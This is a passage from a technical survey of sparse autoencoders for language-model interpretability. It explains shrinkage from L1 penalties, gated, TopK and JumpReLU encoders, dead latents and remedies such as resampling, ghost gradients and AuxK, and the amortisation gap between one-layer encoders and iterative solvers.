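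This corresponds to refitting after the lasso, as Wright and Sharkey note, but it is cruder. A classical refit calculates new coefficients for every input, whereas they multiply a latent by the same factor on every token. A single factor can't correct activations of different sizes that have all been reduced by the same amount. If a feature's true strength is sometimes 0.6 and sometimes 2, and shrinkage reduces these to 0.4 and 1.8, the best factor is about 1.13. This gives 0.45 and 2.03, so the weak activation is still too small and the strong one is now slightly too large.

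Latents with weaker activations needed larger scale factors, as the derivation predicts. Latents that were active more often also needed larger scale factors, which the derivation does not predict, and Wright and Sharkey did not find out why. They also describe a separate source of underestimation, regression dilution. Interference from other features adds noise to the encoder's input, and fitting a relationship to a noisy input gives a slope that is too small. Because this happens in the encoder, rescaling the decoder cannot correct it.

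The length of the reconstruction is an imperfect measure of shrinkage, because it also falls when the dictionary lacks a feature. Suppose that x consists of 2d₃ and a perpendicular part of length 1 that no atom represents. The reconstruction 2d₃ has exactly the right coefficient but is only 89% as long as x. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead use the relative reconstruction bias,

γ = E[‖x̂‖²]/E[x̂·x],

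where E is the average over activations. Dividing all reconstructions by γ makes the average squared error as small as rescaling can make it. The reconstruction 2d₃ has γ = 4/4 = 1, so it is unbiased, while 1.8d₃ has γ = 3.24/3.6 = 0.9.

### Gated encoders

A standard encoder uses the same number to decide whether a latent is active and how strongly. The L1 penalty is useful for the first purpose and harmful for the second. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore gave the encoder two parts, a gate and a magnitude:

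f = 1[W(x − c) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(RW(x − c) + b_mag).

The first factor is 1 for each latent whose gate is open and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies the two factors entry by entry. Both parts use the same weights W, and R only rescales each row of W, so the second part adds two parameters per latent.

The penalty applies only to the gate, but an on-or-off gate has no useful gradient. The loss therefore penalises the positive part of the gate's value before it is converted to 0 or 1. An extra loss term requires these positive parts to reconstruct the activation, which stops the penalty from closing the gates. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it cannot alter the atoms. The design resembles the relaxed lasso in that L1 helps choose the latents and a separate calculation without the penalty sets their sizes.

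On a one-layer model and Pythia-2.8B, γ was close to 1 for gated autoencoders but below 1 for standard ones, where it fell further as the penalty increased. Gated autoencoters typically needed about half as many active latents as standard ones for similar accuracy, even when the standard ones had 50% more latents to offset the extra computation used to train gated ones. Blinded human raters found both types of latents about equally interpretable.

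But correcting the activation sizes explains only a small part of this improvement. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a standard autoencoder's encoder and decoder directions and trained only a new scale and bias for each latent's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap in accuracy. The L1 penalty had apparently also made the autoencoder learn worse directions, which rescaling cannot fix.

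### TopK and JumpReLU

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) dropped the L1 penalty and used the k-sparse design from 2013 with untied weights, which they called TopK. It keeps the k latents with the largest encoder values, and only the reconstruction error trains their sizes. This is a form of hard thresholding in which the threshold varies by token so that exactly k latents are active.

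To test for shrinkage, they kept the atoms and the set of active latents fixed and searched for the non-negative coefficients that gave the smallest error. This is the classical refit, applied separately to each activation. The refit tended to raise the coefficients of ReLU autoencoders trained with L1. For TopK autoencoders, the changes were smaller and about evenly split between increases and decreases. The refit improved both types but closed only part of the gap between them, which agrees with the result for gated encoders.

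TopK has the drawback of using the same number of latents for every token, however simple or complicated the token is. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by giving each latent its own threshold θ. The paper's JumpReLU function outputs z if z exceeds θ and 0 otherwise.

The advantage of a JumpReLU over a ReLU is clearest with interference. Suppose the encoder's value for a latent is 2 when its feature is present and up to 0.3 when the feature is absent. A ReLU needs a bias of −0.3 to remove the false activations, which also reduces the true one to 1.7. Larger encoder weights could restore it to 2, but the output would then be wrong when the feature has a different strength. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 removes the false activations and still outputs exactly 2 when the feature is present.

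Training minimises the squared error plus λ times L0, so each active latent adds the same penalty whatever its size. For a single atom, dropping a coefficient z adds z² to the error and removes a penalty of λ, so the best threshold is √λ. This is classical hard thresholding, with the threshold learned during training.

Thresholds are hard to train because a small change in one affects the loss only for activations that cross it, so the threshold's gradient for any one activation is almost always zero. But the average loss over all activations changes smoothly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its slope from activations within a narrow band around the threshold. The L0 penalty affects only the thresholds, and the other parameters are trained on the reconstruction error alone.

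They compared the designs on Gemma 2 9B, using about 131,000 latents. With the same number of active latents, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK and more accurately than gated encoders. Human raters found all three similarly interpretable. But JumpReLU and TopK produced more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than gated encoders did, and these tended to be harder to interpret. Such latents made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than about 80.

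### Encoders in use in 2026

By 2026, L0-style selection had largely replaced the plain L1 penalty. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a 2025 post, describes BatchTopK as the usual choice because it is easier to train than JumpReLU. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. Research on gated encoders continues, for example in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

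*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is a large public collection of autoencoders based on JumpReLU, trained on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the training also penalises latents that are active too often, which addresses the problem seen in the original version.

Anthropic has combined JumpReLU with a non-convex penalty. Its researchers proposed replacing L1 with a hyperbolic tangent in the Transformer Circuits Thread in February 2024, and their January 2025 update there applies tanh(cfᵢ‖dᵢ‖) to each latent, where c is a constant. Like MCP, this function levels off. With c = 1 and atoms of length one, its slope is 1 at a coefficient of zero, 0.42 at 1 and 0.07 at 2, so strong activations shrink very little. Weak activations may still shrink because the tanh penalty, unlike the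 original JumpReLU penalty, can affect all the encoder's parameters.

### Distortions that remain without L1

Activations can still be too small after the L1 penalty is removed. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes latents that are inactive on some inputs where their feature is present. Suppose a model has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, and every algebra token has both, each with a strength of 1. With separate atoms, reconstructing such a token takes two active latents. If the algebra atom also includes the mathematics direction, the algebra latent alone reconstructs the token exactly, and the mathematics latent stays inactive. This reduces an L0 penalty as well as an L1 penalty.

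Absorption can look like shrinkage. If mathematics has a strength of 1.5 on an algebra token, the combined atom accounts for 1 of that and the mathematics latent outputs only 0.5. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* calls this partial absorption and reproduces it with artificial features whose strengths vary relative to each other. The same researchers had first found absorption in the original Gemma Scope autoencoders, which used JumpReLU. Gemma Scope 2 therefore adds a Matryoshka loss, which reduces absorption by requiring smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on their own.

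Another distortion comes from the reconstruction error itself. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary has too few latents for all the features, it mixes correlated features. Suppose one feature, (1, 0), is always present, a second, (0, 1), accompanies it half the time, and the dictionary has only one atom. The correct atom for the first feature gives an average squared error of 0.5. Tilting it to (0.85, 0.53) lowers the error to 0.19, so minimizing reconstruction error tilts the atom even without a sparsity penalty.

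## Dead latents: why parts of the dictionary stop being used

The second defect of the early sparse autoencoders was that many latents stopped activating. A dead latent is zero on all or nearly all inputs. It contributes nothing to reconstruction, but the encoder still computes its value for every token. When Gao and colleagues did nothing to prevent this, up to 90% of their latents died. They also note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were alive.

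### Why an inactive latent stays inactive

For latent i, the encoder computes zᵢ = wᵢ·(x − c) + bᵢ, where wᵢ is the latent's row of W, and the ReLU turns this into fᵢ. Let r = x − x̂ be the residual. If the loss is ½‖r‖² + λ‖f‖₁ and zᵢ is positive, a gradient step of size η makes these changes:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + η(dᵢ·r − λ)

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(dᵢ·r − λ)(x − c)

dᵢ ← dᵢ + ηfᵢr

If zᵢ is negative, the encoder weights and bias get no gradient because the ReLU is flat there, and the atom gets none because fᵢ is zero. A latent whose zᵢ is negative on every input therefore cannot recover through changes to its own parameters. It can become active again only if something it shares with the other latents changes, such as the offset c.

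An active latent becomes stronger only if the factor dᵢ·r − λ is positive, meaning that its atom's dot product with the residual exceeds λ. Otherwise it becomes weaker. The factor is rarely positive for a new latent with a random atom, because in 512 dimensions the cosine similarity between a random atom and the residual is typically about ±0.04. If the residual has length 1 and λ is 0.2, nearly every activation lowers the bias, and the latent may become inactive on every input before its atom has aligned with a useful direction.

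A high learning rate can have the same effect in a single step. Suppose a latent's feature has a strength of at most 1, and the encoder currently outputs 3 at strength 1, with wᵢ = 3dᵢ and the bias and offset both zero. With λ = 0.2 and the atom held fixed, a step of size 0.5 lowers the output to 0.8, the best value under the L1 penalty. A step of size 0.7 lowers zᵢ to −0.08. Weaker occurrences of the feature give even lower values, so the latent is dead.

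The optimiser can also move a latent's parameters too far. Adam, the usual choice, keeps running averages of each parameter's past gradients and of their squares, so it continues to update a parameter after the gradient has vanished. With its standard settings and a previously steady gradient, the parameter moves about nine more full steps in the old direction. When a rare latent stays inactive for a long time, the average of squared gradients decays almost to zero. Adam divides by the square root of this average, so one isolated activation eventually moves the parameter by about 32 times the learning rate.

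Bricken and colleagues found that the number of dead latents depended on the optimiser and rose when the learning rate was too high, the batches were too small, training ran for too many steps or the data was repetitive. In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team switched off Adam's averaging of past gradients, which sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference. Without the averaging, a latent's weights stop moving once its gradient vanishes, but an isolated activation still moves them just as far in total, in one step instead of several.

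### Unused atoms in classical dictionary learning

Solvers such as ISTA and OMP have no encoder weights that can keep an atom inactive permanently. ISTA also compares dᵢ·r with λ, but for every atom on every input, including inactive atoms. OMP selects the atom that best matches the residual, however long that atom has gone unused. For example, if x = 2d₃, OMP selects d₃ in its first step. An SAE latent with the same atom, encoder weights equal to d₃ and a bias of −3 computes 2 − 3 = −1 and stays inactive, even though its atom points in exactly the same direction as x.

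An atom can still go unused in classical dictionary learning if it matches no residual well enough. The dictionary update does not move such an atom, because its coefficients are all zero. K-SVD's inventors therefore recommended replacing any atom used by too few vectors. The replacement was the training vector that the rest of the dictionary represented worst, rescaled to length one. Mairal and colleagues mention the simpler practice of substituting a randomly chosen training vector. Dead atoms may be less common when an iterative solver computes the coefficients, since a run on GPT-2 that used one produced none.

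### What dead latents indicated in toy data

Sharkey and colleagues used dead latents as one guide to choosing a dictionary's settings. In their experiments on artificial data, almost no latents died when the dictionary had no more atoms than the data had true features. Dead latents appeared when the dictionary was too large or the L1 coefficient too high.

The update rule explains why surplus latents die. Suppose a feature has strength 1, λ is 0.2, and one latent already has the correct atom d and outputs 0.8. The residual is then 0.2d. If a second latent's atom has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with d, its inner product with the residual is only 0.18, which is less than λ, so training weakens the latent. For an exact duplicate, the inner product is 0.2, equal to λ, so training neither strengthens nor weakens it. Sharkey and colleagues therefore expected an oversized dictionary to contain dead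 latents, repeated features or both.

In language models, dead latents are poor evidence that a dictionary is large enough. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had about 22 million dead latents, yet it lacked latents for many of the London boroughs. Training had not used the dead latents to represent the missing features.

### Dead, rare and almost dead

A latent that is seldom active may represent a rare feature or nothing at all. Bricken and colleagues measured each latent's feature density, the fraction of tokens on which it is active. One of their logarithmic histograms of these densities has peaks near one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Almost all the latents around the first peak seemed interpretable, but almost none around the second did. They called the second group the ultralow density cluster and concluded that it was probably an artefact of training the autoencoder.

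The two groups overlapped in dictionaries with many latents and a high L1 coefficient, so density alone could not always separate them. Adding the latent's bias and the inner product between its encoder weights and its atom did separate them. With longer training, more of the ultralow-density latents died. A count of dead latents can therefore understate how much of the dictionary is useless.

A latent with low density can still be interpretable. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent for an elevated hemidiaphragm, in which one side of the diaphragm sits too high. The latent was active on only 159 of 500,000 samples, but its description predicted its activity with an F1 score of 0.97. Across the whole dictionary, density and interpretability were uncorrelated.

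The number of dead latents also depends on how long researchers wait before declaring one dead. The table gives the probability that a latent stays inactive throughout each of three waiting periods that Anthropic and OpenAI have used, assuming that its activations are independent from token to token.

| Density | 2 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 102 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
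| 1 in 10 million | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 100 million | 98% | 90% | 36% |

Latents at Bricken and colleagues' higher peak count as alive under all three definitions, but most of the ultralow cluster would count as dead under the first and alive under the last. The same ambiguity appears in *SynthSAEBench*, which tests autoencoders on artificial data. With about 15 active latents per input, some designs seemed to have many dead latents despite a loss term meant to revive them. These latents still activated occasionally, which suggests that training had settled into a poor local minimum.

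### One shared encoder direction

Neel Nanda's replication on another one-layer model produced no dead latents, but more than half were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. The encoder weights of these rare latents all pointed in nearly the same direction, although their atoms did not. On one input, 95% of them were active at once. Training from a different random start gave the same direction, so Nanda thought it reflected something real about the language model. He could not work out what it meant. When he forced the encoder weights to be perpendicular to this direction, a new cluster formed around another one.

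Templeton, Batson and Henighan proposed an explanation in the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes. The rare latents have almost all their encoder weight on a few of the language model's neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. Because the autoencoder subtracts the offset c from its input, the encoder receives a nearly constant non-zero value for each of these neurons, and the weight on that value acts as an additional negative bias. For example, if a neuron is normally 0 and its offset is 0.1, the encoder receives −0.1 on almost every token, and a weight of 2 adds −0.2 to zᵢ.

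Training lowers zᵢ through these weights as well as through the bias, and it does so in the same way for every latent that hasn't learned a useful atom. That accounts for the common direction. It would also explain why an unusual input can activate most of the cluster together, since a token that strongly activates one of these neurons raises zᵢ for every latent in the cluster. On this account, the direction comes from the language model's activations but isn't a feature. The underlying problem is that the L1 penalty makes latents stop activating before they become useful.

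### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues' remedy was to give dead latents new weights during training, much as K-SVD replaces unused atoms. They had to reset the encoder too:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have been inactive for the previous 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activations.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on a random sample of 819,200 activations.
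3. Give each activation a probability proportional to the square of its loss, so that one with three times the loss is nine times as likely to be chosen.
4. For each dead latent, draw an activation with these probabilities, rescale it to length one and use it as the new atom.
5. Point the encoder weights in the same direction, with a length equal to 20% of the average for living latents, and set the bias to zero.
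6. Reset Adam's running averages for all the parameters that have changed.

With a bias of zero, a reinitialized latent could be active on about half of all inputs. Its encoder weights start with a small norm so that its activations are weak at first, which limits the disruption. Resetting Adam's running averages prevents gradients from before the reinitialization from moving the new weights.

This procedure worked better than either doing nothing or giving dead latents fresh random weights. It lowered the total loss and increased the number of latents in the interpretable, higher-density group. But each resampling caused a spike in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge. All four resamplings took place in the first tenth of a run of one million steps, so latents that died later stayed dead.

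### Ghost gradients

Resampling became less effective as dictionaries grew. In the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn and Templeton reported that more than half the latents in a very large autoencoder could easily be dead despite it. They proposed ghost gradients, an additional loss term that gives dead latents a gradient at every training step:

1. Run the autoencoder as usual and record the residual r and the reconstruction error.
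2. Run it again with only the latents that have been inactive for 2 million tokens, replacing the ReLU with the exponential function.
3. Scale the output of this second run to half the length of r.
4. Compute the squared error between the scaled output and r.
5. Rescale that error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error, and add it to the loss.

The gradient computation treats the scale factors as constants. The exponential has a positive slope everywhere, even where a ReLU is flat. At zᵢ = −3, for example, its slope is about 0.05. Because the scaled output is shorter than the residual, the gradient tends to raise zᵢ and turn the atom towards the residual.

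Ghost gradients left very few dead latents, and often none. Autoencoders trained with them performed at least as well as those trained with resampling when both had the same number of living latents. The method roughly doubled the computation needed for training, which Jermyn and Templeton considered worthwhile if more than half the latents would otherwise be dead.

The case for ghost gradients soon weakened. In February, Tom Conerly reported that a bug had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, and that fixing it made the training loss worse. Ghost gradients had helped considerably on one-layer models, but early experiments on larger models showed little difference. Google DeepMind's team found that ghost gradients did worse than resampling, but became competitive when the team multiplied the extra loss by the proportion of dead latents. Without this factor, step 5 makes the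 extra loss as large when one latent is dead as when half of them are.

In March, Anthropic's team reported that other improvements to training had made several of their earlier interventions unnecessary. The April issue of *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a setup that left fewer than 1% of latents dead without resampling or ghost gradients. Its atoms no longer had a fixed length, the encoder weights started as the transpose of the decoder weights, and λ rose from zero to its full value over the first 5% of training. This setup worked for dictionaries with several million latents, whereas the earlier one had often produced many dead or nearly identical latents in large dictionaries.

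### Initialisation and the auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues also started with encoder weights parallel to the atoms. This helps early in training, when the autoencoder reconstructs little and r is close to x − c. If wᵢ points along dᵢ and the bias is zero, the latent is active only when dᵢ·(x − c) is positive, so its atom can reduce the error on almost every input that activates it. If the two directions are random and unrelated, the atom increases the error on about half of the inputs that activate the latent. The weights are not tied, so the two directions can still diverge later in training.

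Their second measure was an auxiliary loss called AuxK. It selects the k_aux dead latents with the largest encoder values, typically 512 of them, and uses them to reconstruct the residual. If r̂ is this reconstruction, the full loss is

‖r‖² + α‖r − r̂‖²,

where α is usually 1/32. A latent counts as dead after 10 million tokens without activity. Like ghost gradients, AuxK trains dead latents on what the living ones have missed, but it reuses the encoder values from the ordinary pass and so adds only about 10% to the computation.

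The figure of up to 90% dead comes from tests on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents, 32 active per token. Most of the improvement came from combining AuxK with the parallel initialisation. The number of dead latents rose early in training and then fell. In their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, 7% of the latents (more than a million) were dead at the end, a far smaller share than in Templeton and colleagues' 34-million-latent dictionary.

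In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Conerly and colleagues describe another way to provide the missing gradient. They add a penalty whenever a latent is inactive, which pushes it back towards its threshold. The coefficient has to be tiny (they use 3 × 10⁻⁶) because a latent with a density of one in 100,000 is inactive about 100,000 times for every time it is active. They call the penalty extremely helpful. They also set each latent's initial bias so that about 10,000 latents are active on every input at first, and they raise the sparsity penalty gradually throughout training.

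These remedies can hide how readily latents still die. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that without the auxiliary loss, 54% to 69% of the latents in a standard autoencoder were dead on three layers of Gemma-2-2B. When the encoder scored its inputs by cosine similarity instead of inner product, at most 0.1% were dead. On another model, the same change reduced the dead fraction from 78% to 28% in one layer but only from 83% to 72% in another. With the auxiliary loss, almost no latents were dead under either method.

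### When the activations themselves are the cause

Even with an auxiliary loss, autoencoders trained on some networks have far more dead latents than those trained on others. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with identical settings on different networks. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. On networks where many latents were dead, most of those latents were dead before training began.

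The reason is a large constant component in the activations. If μ is the average activation and the biases start at zero, then

zᵢ = wᵢ·μ + wᵢ·(x − μ).

The first term is the same for every input, and only the second depends on the input's content. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An encoder weight of 0.01 on that coordinate adds 10 to zᵢ, so the latent is active on every input, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10, so the latent is never active.

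Simon and colleagues measure the problem with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. For random initial weights and 100,000 inputs, they derive the fraction of latents that start below zero on every input as approximately

Φ(−4.26/γ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is 20% when γ is 5 and 39% when it is 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, and it can never exceed 50%. TopK selection adds a second way to die, because a latent with a positive value is still unused if it never ranks among the k largest. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, their formula for this case gives 98% dead at γ = 15. Across 454 combinations of models and layers, the rank correlation between γ and the initial dead fraction was 0.82 for the first cause and 0.89 for the second.

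Latents that only lose the competition can revive fairly quickly, as the winners learn to produce smaller values. In experiments on artificial data with γ = 20, this took about 200,000 steps. Latents below zero on every input recovered only as the shared offset c approached μ, and they never recovered when Simon and colleagues froze the offset. At γ = 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. AuxK does little for latents that are below zero on every input, because it also applies a ReLU and so gives them no gradient. It mainly helped by keeping further latents from falling below zero during training.

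The remedy is to set c to the centre of the activations before training. On AlphaFold3, this reduced the initial dead fraction from 98% to under 5%. On a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training, 25% with AuxK, and almost none with a centred start. The additional live latents were useful, since a centred dictionary with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 captured 73. Bricken and colleagues (in 2023) and Gao and colleagues had already initialised c this way, but some later autoencoders omitted the step.

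Centring does not prevent dead latents when the activations vary mostly along a few directions. In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance, and 73% of latents were dead at the start of training even after centring. Most random encoder directions barely overlap with those four components, so TopK never selects their latents. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance along every principal component removed the dead latents.

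A milder version of this problem affects language models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how many directions activations effectively use. Their measure, the effective rank, is 2 for two directions of equal size but 1.4 if one is nine times as large as the other. The effective rank was about 90% of the full dimension for the residual stream and MLP outputs, and about 60% for attention outputs. In a public collection of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, those trained on activations with lower effective rank had more dead latents.

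Wang and colleagues therefore projected the initial random atoms onto the directions in which the activations vary most, and set the encoder weights to match. They combined this with SparseAdam, a version of Adam that updates a parameter and its running averages only when the parameter receives a gradient. In an autoencoder with a million latents, trained on attention outputs, the two changes reduced the fraction of dead latents from 87% to below 1%.

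Neither geometric explanation covers every case. Centring made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia, whose activations have a small average relative to their variation. Simon and colleagues also found that a high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty could cause latents to die during training even when none were dead at the start.

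## What is lost when an encoder replaces the solver

Researchers largely fixed shrinkage and dead latents by changing the loss, the activation function and the initial weights, but they kept an encoder that computes each latent's value from one weighted sum of the activation's entries. This restriction causes other errors, because finding the right code often requires adjusting the coefficients of overlapping atoms in relation to one another.

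### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the difference in quality between the code an encoder outputs and the best code optimisation can find. Quality can be measured by the L1 objective. For the input d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the untied encoder constructed earlier outputs 0.33d₃, which has an objective of 0.289 when λ is 0.2. The best code is 0.8d₃, with an objective of 0.18, so the gap is 0.109.

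With artificial data, researchers can instead compare each code with the true one, and this measure need not agree with the objective. For a given dictionary, a solver that converges never has a worse objective value than the encoder. But if the dictionary's atoms point in the wrong directions, a better objective value may not bring the code closer to the true one.

### Why a single layer cannot recover every code

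O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the amortisation gap is unavoidable under superposition. Suppose up to k of m features are active at once, where k is at least 2, and the dictionary compresses the m features into fewer than m dimensions while still letting a solver recover every code. Then no encoder made of one linear map followed by a ReLU can recover every code.

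The three colour directions used earlier give a small example of the loss. Each pair of directions has a cosine of −0.5, and a solver can recover any non-negative code with one or two active colours. An encoder whose weights equal the atoms handles single colours correctly. For red alone, the three weighted sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. But when red and green are both active with strength 1, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the encoder outputs both colours at half their true strength.

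No other weights solve the problem. For the red latent to output the correct value when red is alone, its weights must have an inner product of 1 with the red atom. Adding green or blue must not change that output, so the weights must have an inner product of 0 with both the green and blue atoms. But the three atoms add up to zero, so the red atom is minus the sum of the other two. Its inner product with the weights must then be 0 as well as 1, which is impossible.

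In general, each latent's weights must have an inner product of 1 with its own atom and 0 with every other atom. When there are more atoms than dimensions, at least one atom is a weighted sum of the others, and its latent cannot meet both requirements. O'Neill and colleagues express this in terms of rank. WD would have to be the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m, but its rank cannot exceed the number of dimensions, n. A bias does not help when strengths vary, because only a latent with zero bias can output the correct strength at every level. A JumpReLU does not help either, because it leaves the weighted sum unchanged whenever the latent is active.

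The theorem does not establish how large the gap is or how often it matters. It is compatible with earlier theorems, by Rangamani and colleagues in 2018 and Nguyen and colleagues in 2019, in which one-layer autoencoders recover sparse codes. Those theorems assume that the weights start close to the true dictionary and that the codes come from a suitable random distribution. They also allow approximate answers or a small chance of failure, whereas O'Neill and colleagues require an exact answer for every permitted code. In the colour example, an encoder would do well on average if two colours rarely appeared together. The theorem does not apply to networks with several layers, such as learned ISTA, because later layers can correct the interference that earlier ones leave.

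Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, extended the result to noisy data and features that are either on or off. In this setting, the best output for a latent is the probability that its feature is present, given x. They proved that no function of a single weighted sum can equal this probability for every x if the feature's atom overlaps another atom without being parallel to it. This holds even when the dictionary isn't overcomplete.

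In their example, either rain or a sprinkler could explain a wet lawn. A wet roof points to rain and so makes the sprinkler less likely, although it is not direct evidence about the sprinkler. How much the roof matters depends on how wet the lawn is, and a fixed weighted sum can't express that dependence. The result applies to ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold. TopK is an exception because whether a latent is active depends on the values of all the others. The size of an active latent still comes from one weighted sum, though.

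### Testing the gap on artificial data

O'Neill and colleagues compared a standard encoder, a deeper encoder with a hidden layer, and iterative solvers on 8-dimensional data with 16 features, three of them active at a time. To score each method, they matched each true feature with one latent, correlated the strengths of the two, and averaged the correlations across all pairs. A perfect method scores 1.

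| What the methods had to work with | Scores for the codes |
|---|---|
| The true codes, as training examples | The deeper encoder scored about 0.1 higher than the standard one |
| The true dictionary | The deeper encoder scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and a solver scored highest |
| Only the data | Sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the rest, and a solver on the autoencoder's dictionary scored about the same as the encoder |

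The last two rows together show that replacing the encoder with a solver helped when the dictionary was correct but made little difference when the autoencoder had learned the dictionary itself. Sparse coding, which also used a solver during training, learned a dictionary about 10% closer to the true one.

The deeper encoder's advantage was slightly larger in a test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features. Sparse coding's advantage was largest where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible, and smaller when some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in language.

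### A deeper encoder on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on 406 million tokens, using the 768-dimensional residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 small. The first used a standard encoder, the second used an encoder with a hidden layer of 8,448 units, and the third used 100 steps of the locally competitive algorithm for each batch.

GPT-4o described 500 random latents from each dictionary, based on the text that activated them most and the tokens they promoted. A second instance of GPT-4o used each description to predict which new examples would activate the latent. The interpretability score is the F1 score of those predictions.

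| Measure | Standard encoder | Deeper encoder | Iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Active latents per token | 36 | 31 | 19 |
| Dead latents | 11% | 22% | 0% |
| Median interpretability score | About 0.6 | 0.83 | About 0.6 |

The deeper encoder reconstructed activations more accurately with fewer active latents, and its latents were much easier to describe. The iterative method had the largest error but used only about half as many latents, so the figures do not show which method is better at the same sparsity. None of the iterative method's coefficients were exactly zero, so its count of active latents also depends on the researchers' choice to ignore those below 0.00001.

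O'Neill and colleagues attribute the iterative method's interpretability score to poorly tuned training, and they could not explain why the deeper encoder did so well. The scores also rely on strongly activating examples, a known weakness. The comparison omitted TopK and JumpReLU, so the deeper encoder may have a smaller advantage over the encoders researchers now use.

### Solvers on a fixed dictionary

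The simplest way to reduce the gap is inference-time optimisation, which keeps a trained autoencoder's dictionary and replaces only its encoder. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried this in 2024 with gradient pursuit, a relative of OMP that needs less computation, and found that it outperformed the original encoder. One reader suspected that the gain came from many weak activations and would disappear if the team rounded them down to zero. The team answered that gradient pursuit also did better than letting the encoder choose the latents and optimising only their sizes, which suggests that gradient pursuit chose better latents too.

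Mendoza-Smith found large gains from OMP on dictionaries whose atoms have few non-zero entries. With seven such entries per atom, replacing the encoder with OMP raised the share of the language model's performance preserved by reconstructions by 7 percentage points on Qwen2.5-3B and 12 on Llama-3.2-1B. With 30 entries per atom, the dictionary still did worse than an ordinary one with the same number of parameters, mostly because of the encoder. Mendoza-Smith recommends OMP only for offline analysis because it is much slower than the encoder.

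A solver optimises reconstruction, so better reconstruction is its least surprising benefit. Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) examined other properties in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* and found mixed results, which Vafaii and colleagues summarise. Additional ISTA steps improved the reconstructions of BatchTopK autoencoders but barely changed how well their latents predicted known concepts. Replacing the encoder with ISTA made feature splitting worse in a TopK autoencoder on Gemma and left more latents dead in a standard one on Pythia. On Pythia-160M, however, iterative codes made targeted probes more selective and generally improved the results of interventions on the model's output.

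### Solvers as part of training

If the dictionary limits what a solver can do afterwards, training may need to include the solver. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), Valérie Costa and colleagues replace the encoder with matching pursuit and train the dictionary by gradient descent through all the matching pursuit steps.

This makes overlapping atoms compete, which a standard encoder cannot do. Once one atom accounts for the part they share, the other must match what is left. The early steps also tend to select broad features and the later ones finer details, which suits hierarchical features.

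Barin-Pacela and colleagues object that matching pursuit never revises a coefficient, so the coefficient of the first atom it selects still includes part of what overlapping atoms contribute. They prefer FISTA, which adjusts all the coefficients together, although its L1 penalty shrinks them. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) avoids both problems by refitting the coefficients, provided it has selected the right atoms.

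David Chanin tested matching pursuit autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, using about 32,000 latents and 300 million tokens. According to Vafaii and colleagues, these autoencoders reconstructed activations better than autoencoders with standard encoders, but they were worse at detecting known concepts and took much longer to train. Chanin advised against using them as a first choice for practical work.

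*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) uses matching pursuit with much less computation. It starts with the most frequent activations as its atoms and adds a training activation as a new atom whenever the dictionary reconstructs that activation too poorly. Trained on a million tokens, ITDA matched autoencoders trained on hundreds of millions. Training took about 1% of the usual time, so the researchers could apply ITDA to Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

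The drawback is that each atom is a whole activation. If activations are sums of many features, most atoms will be mixtures of features even when they reconstruct other activations well.

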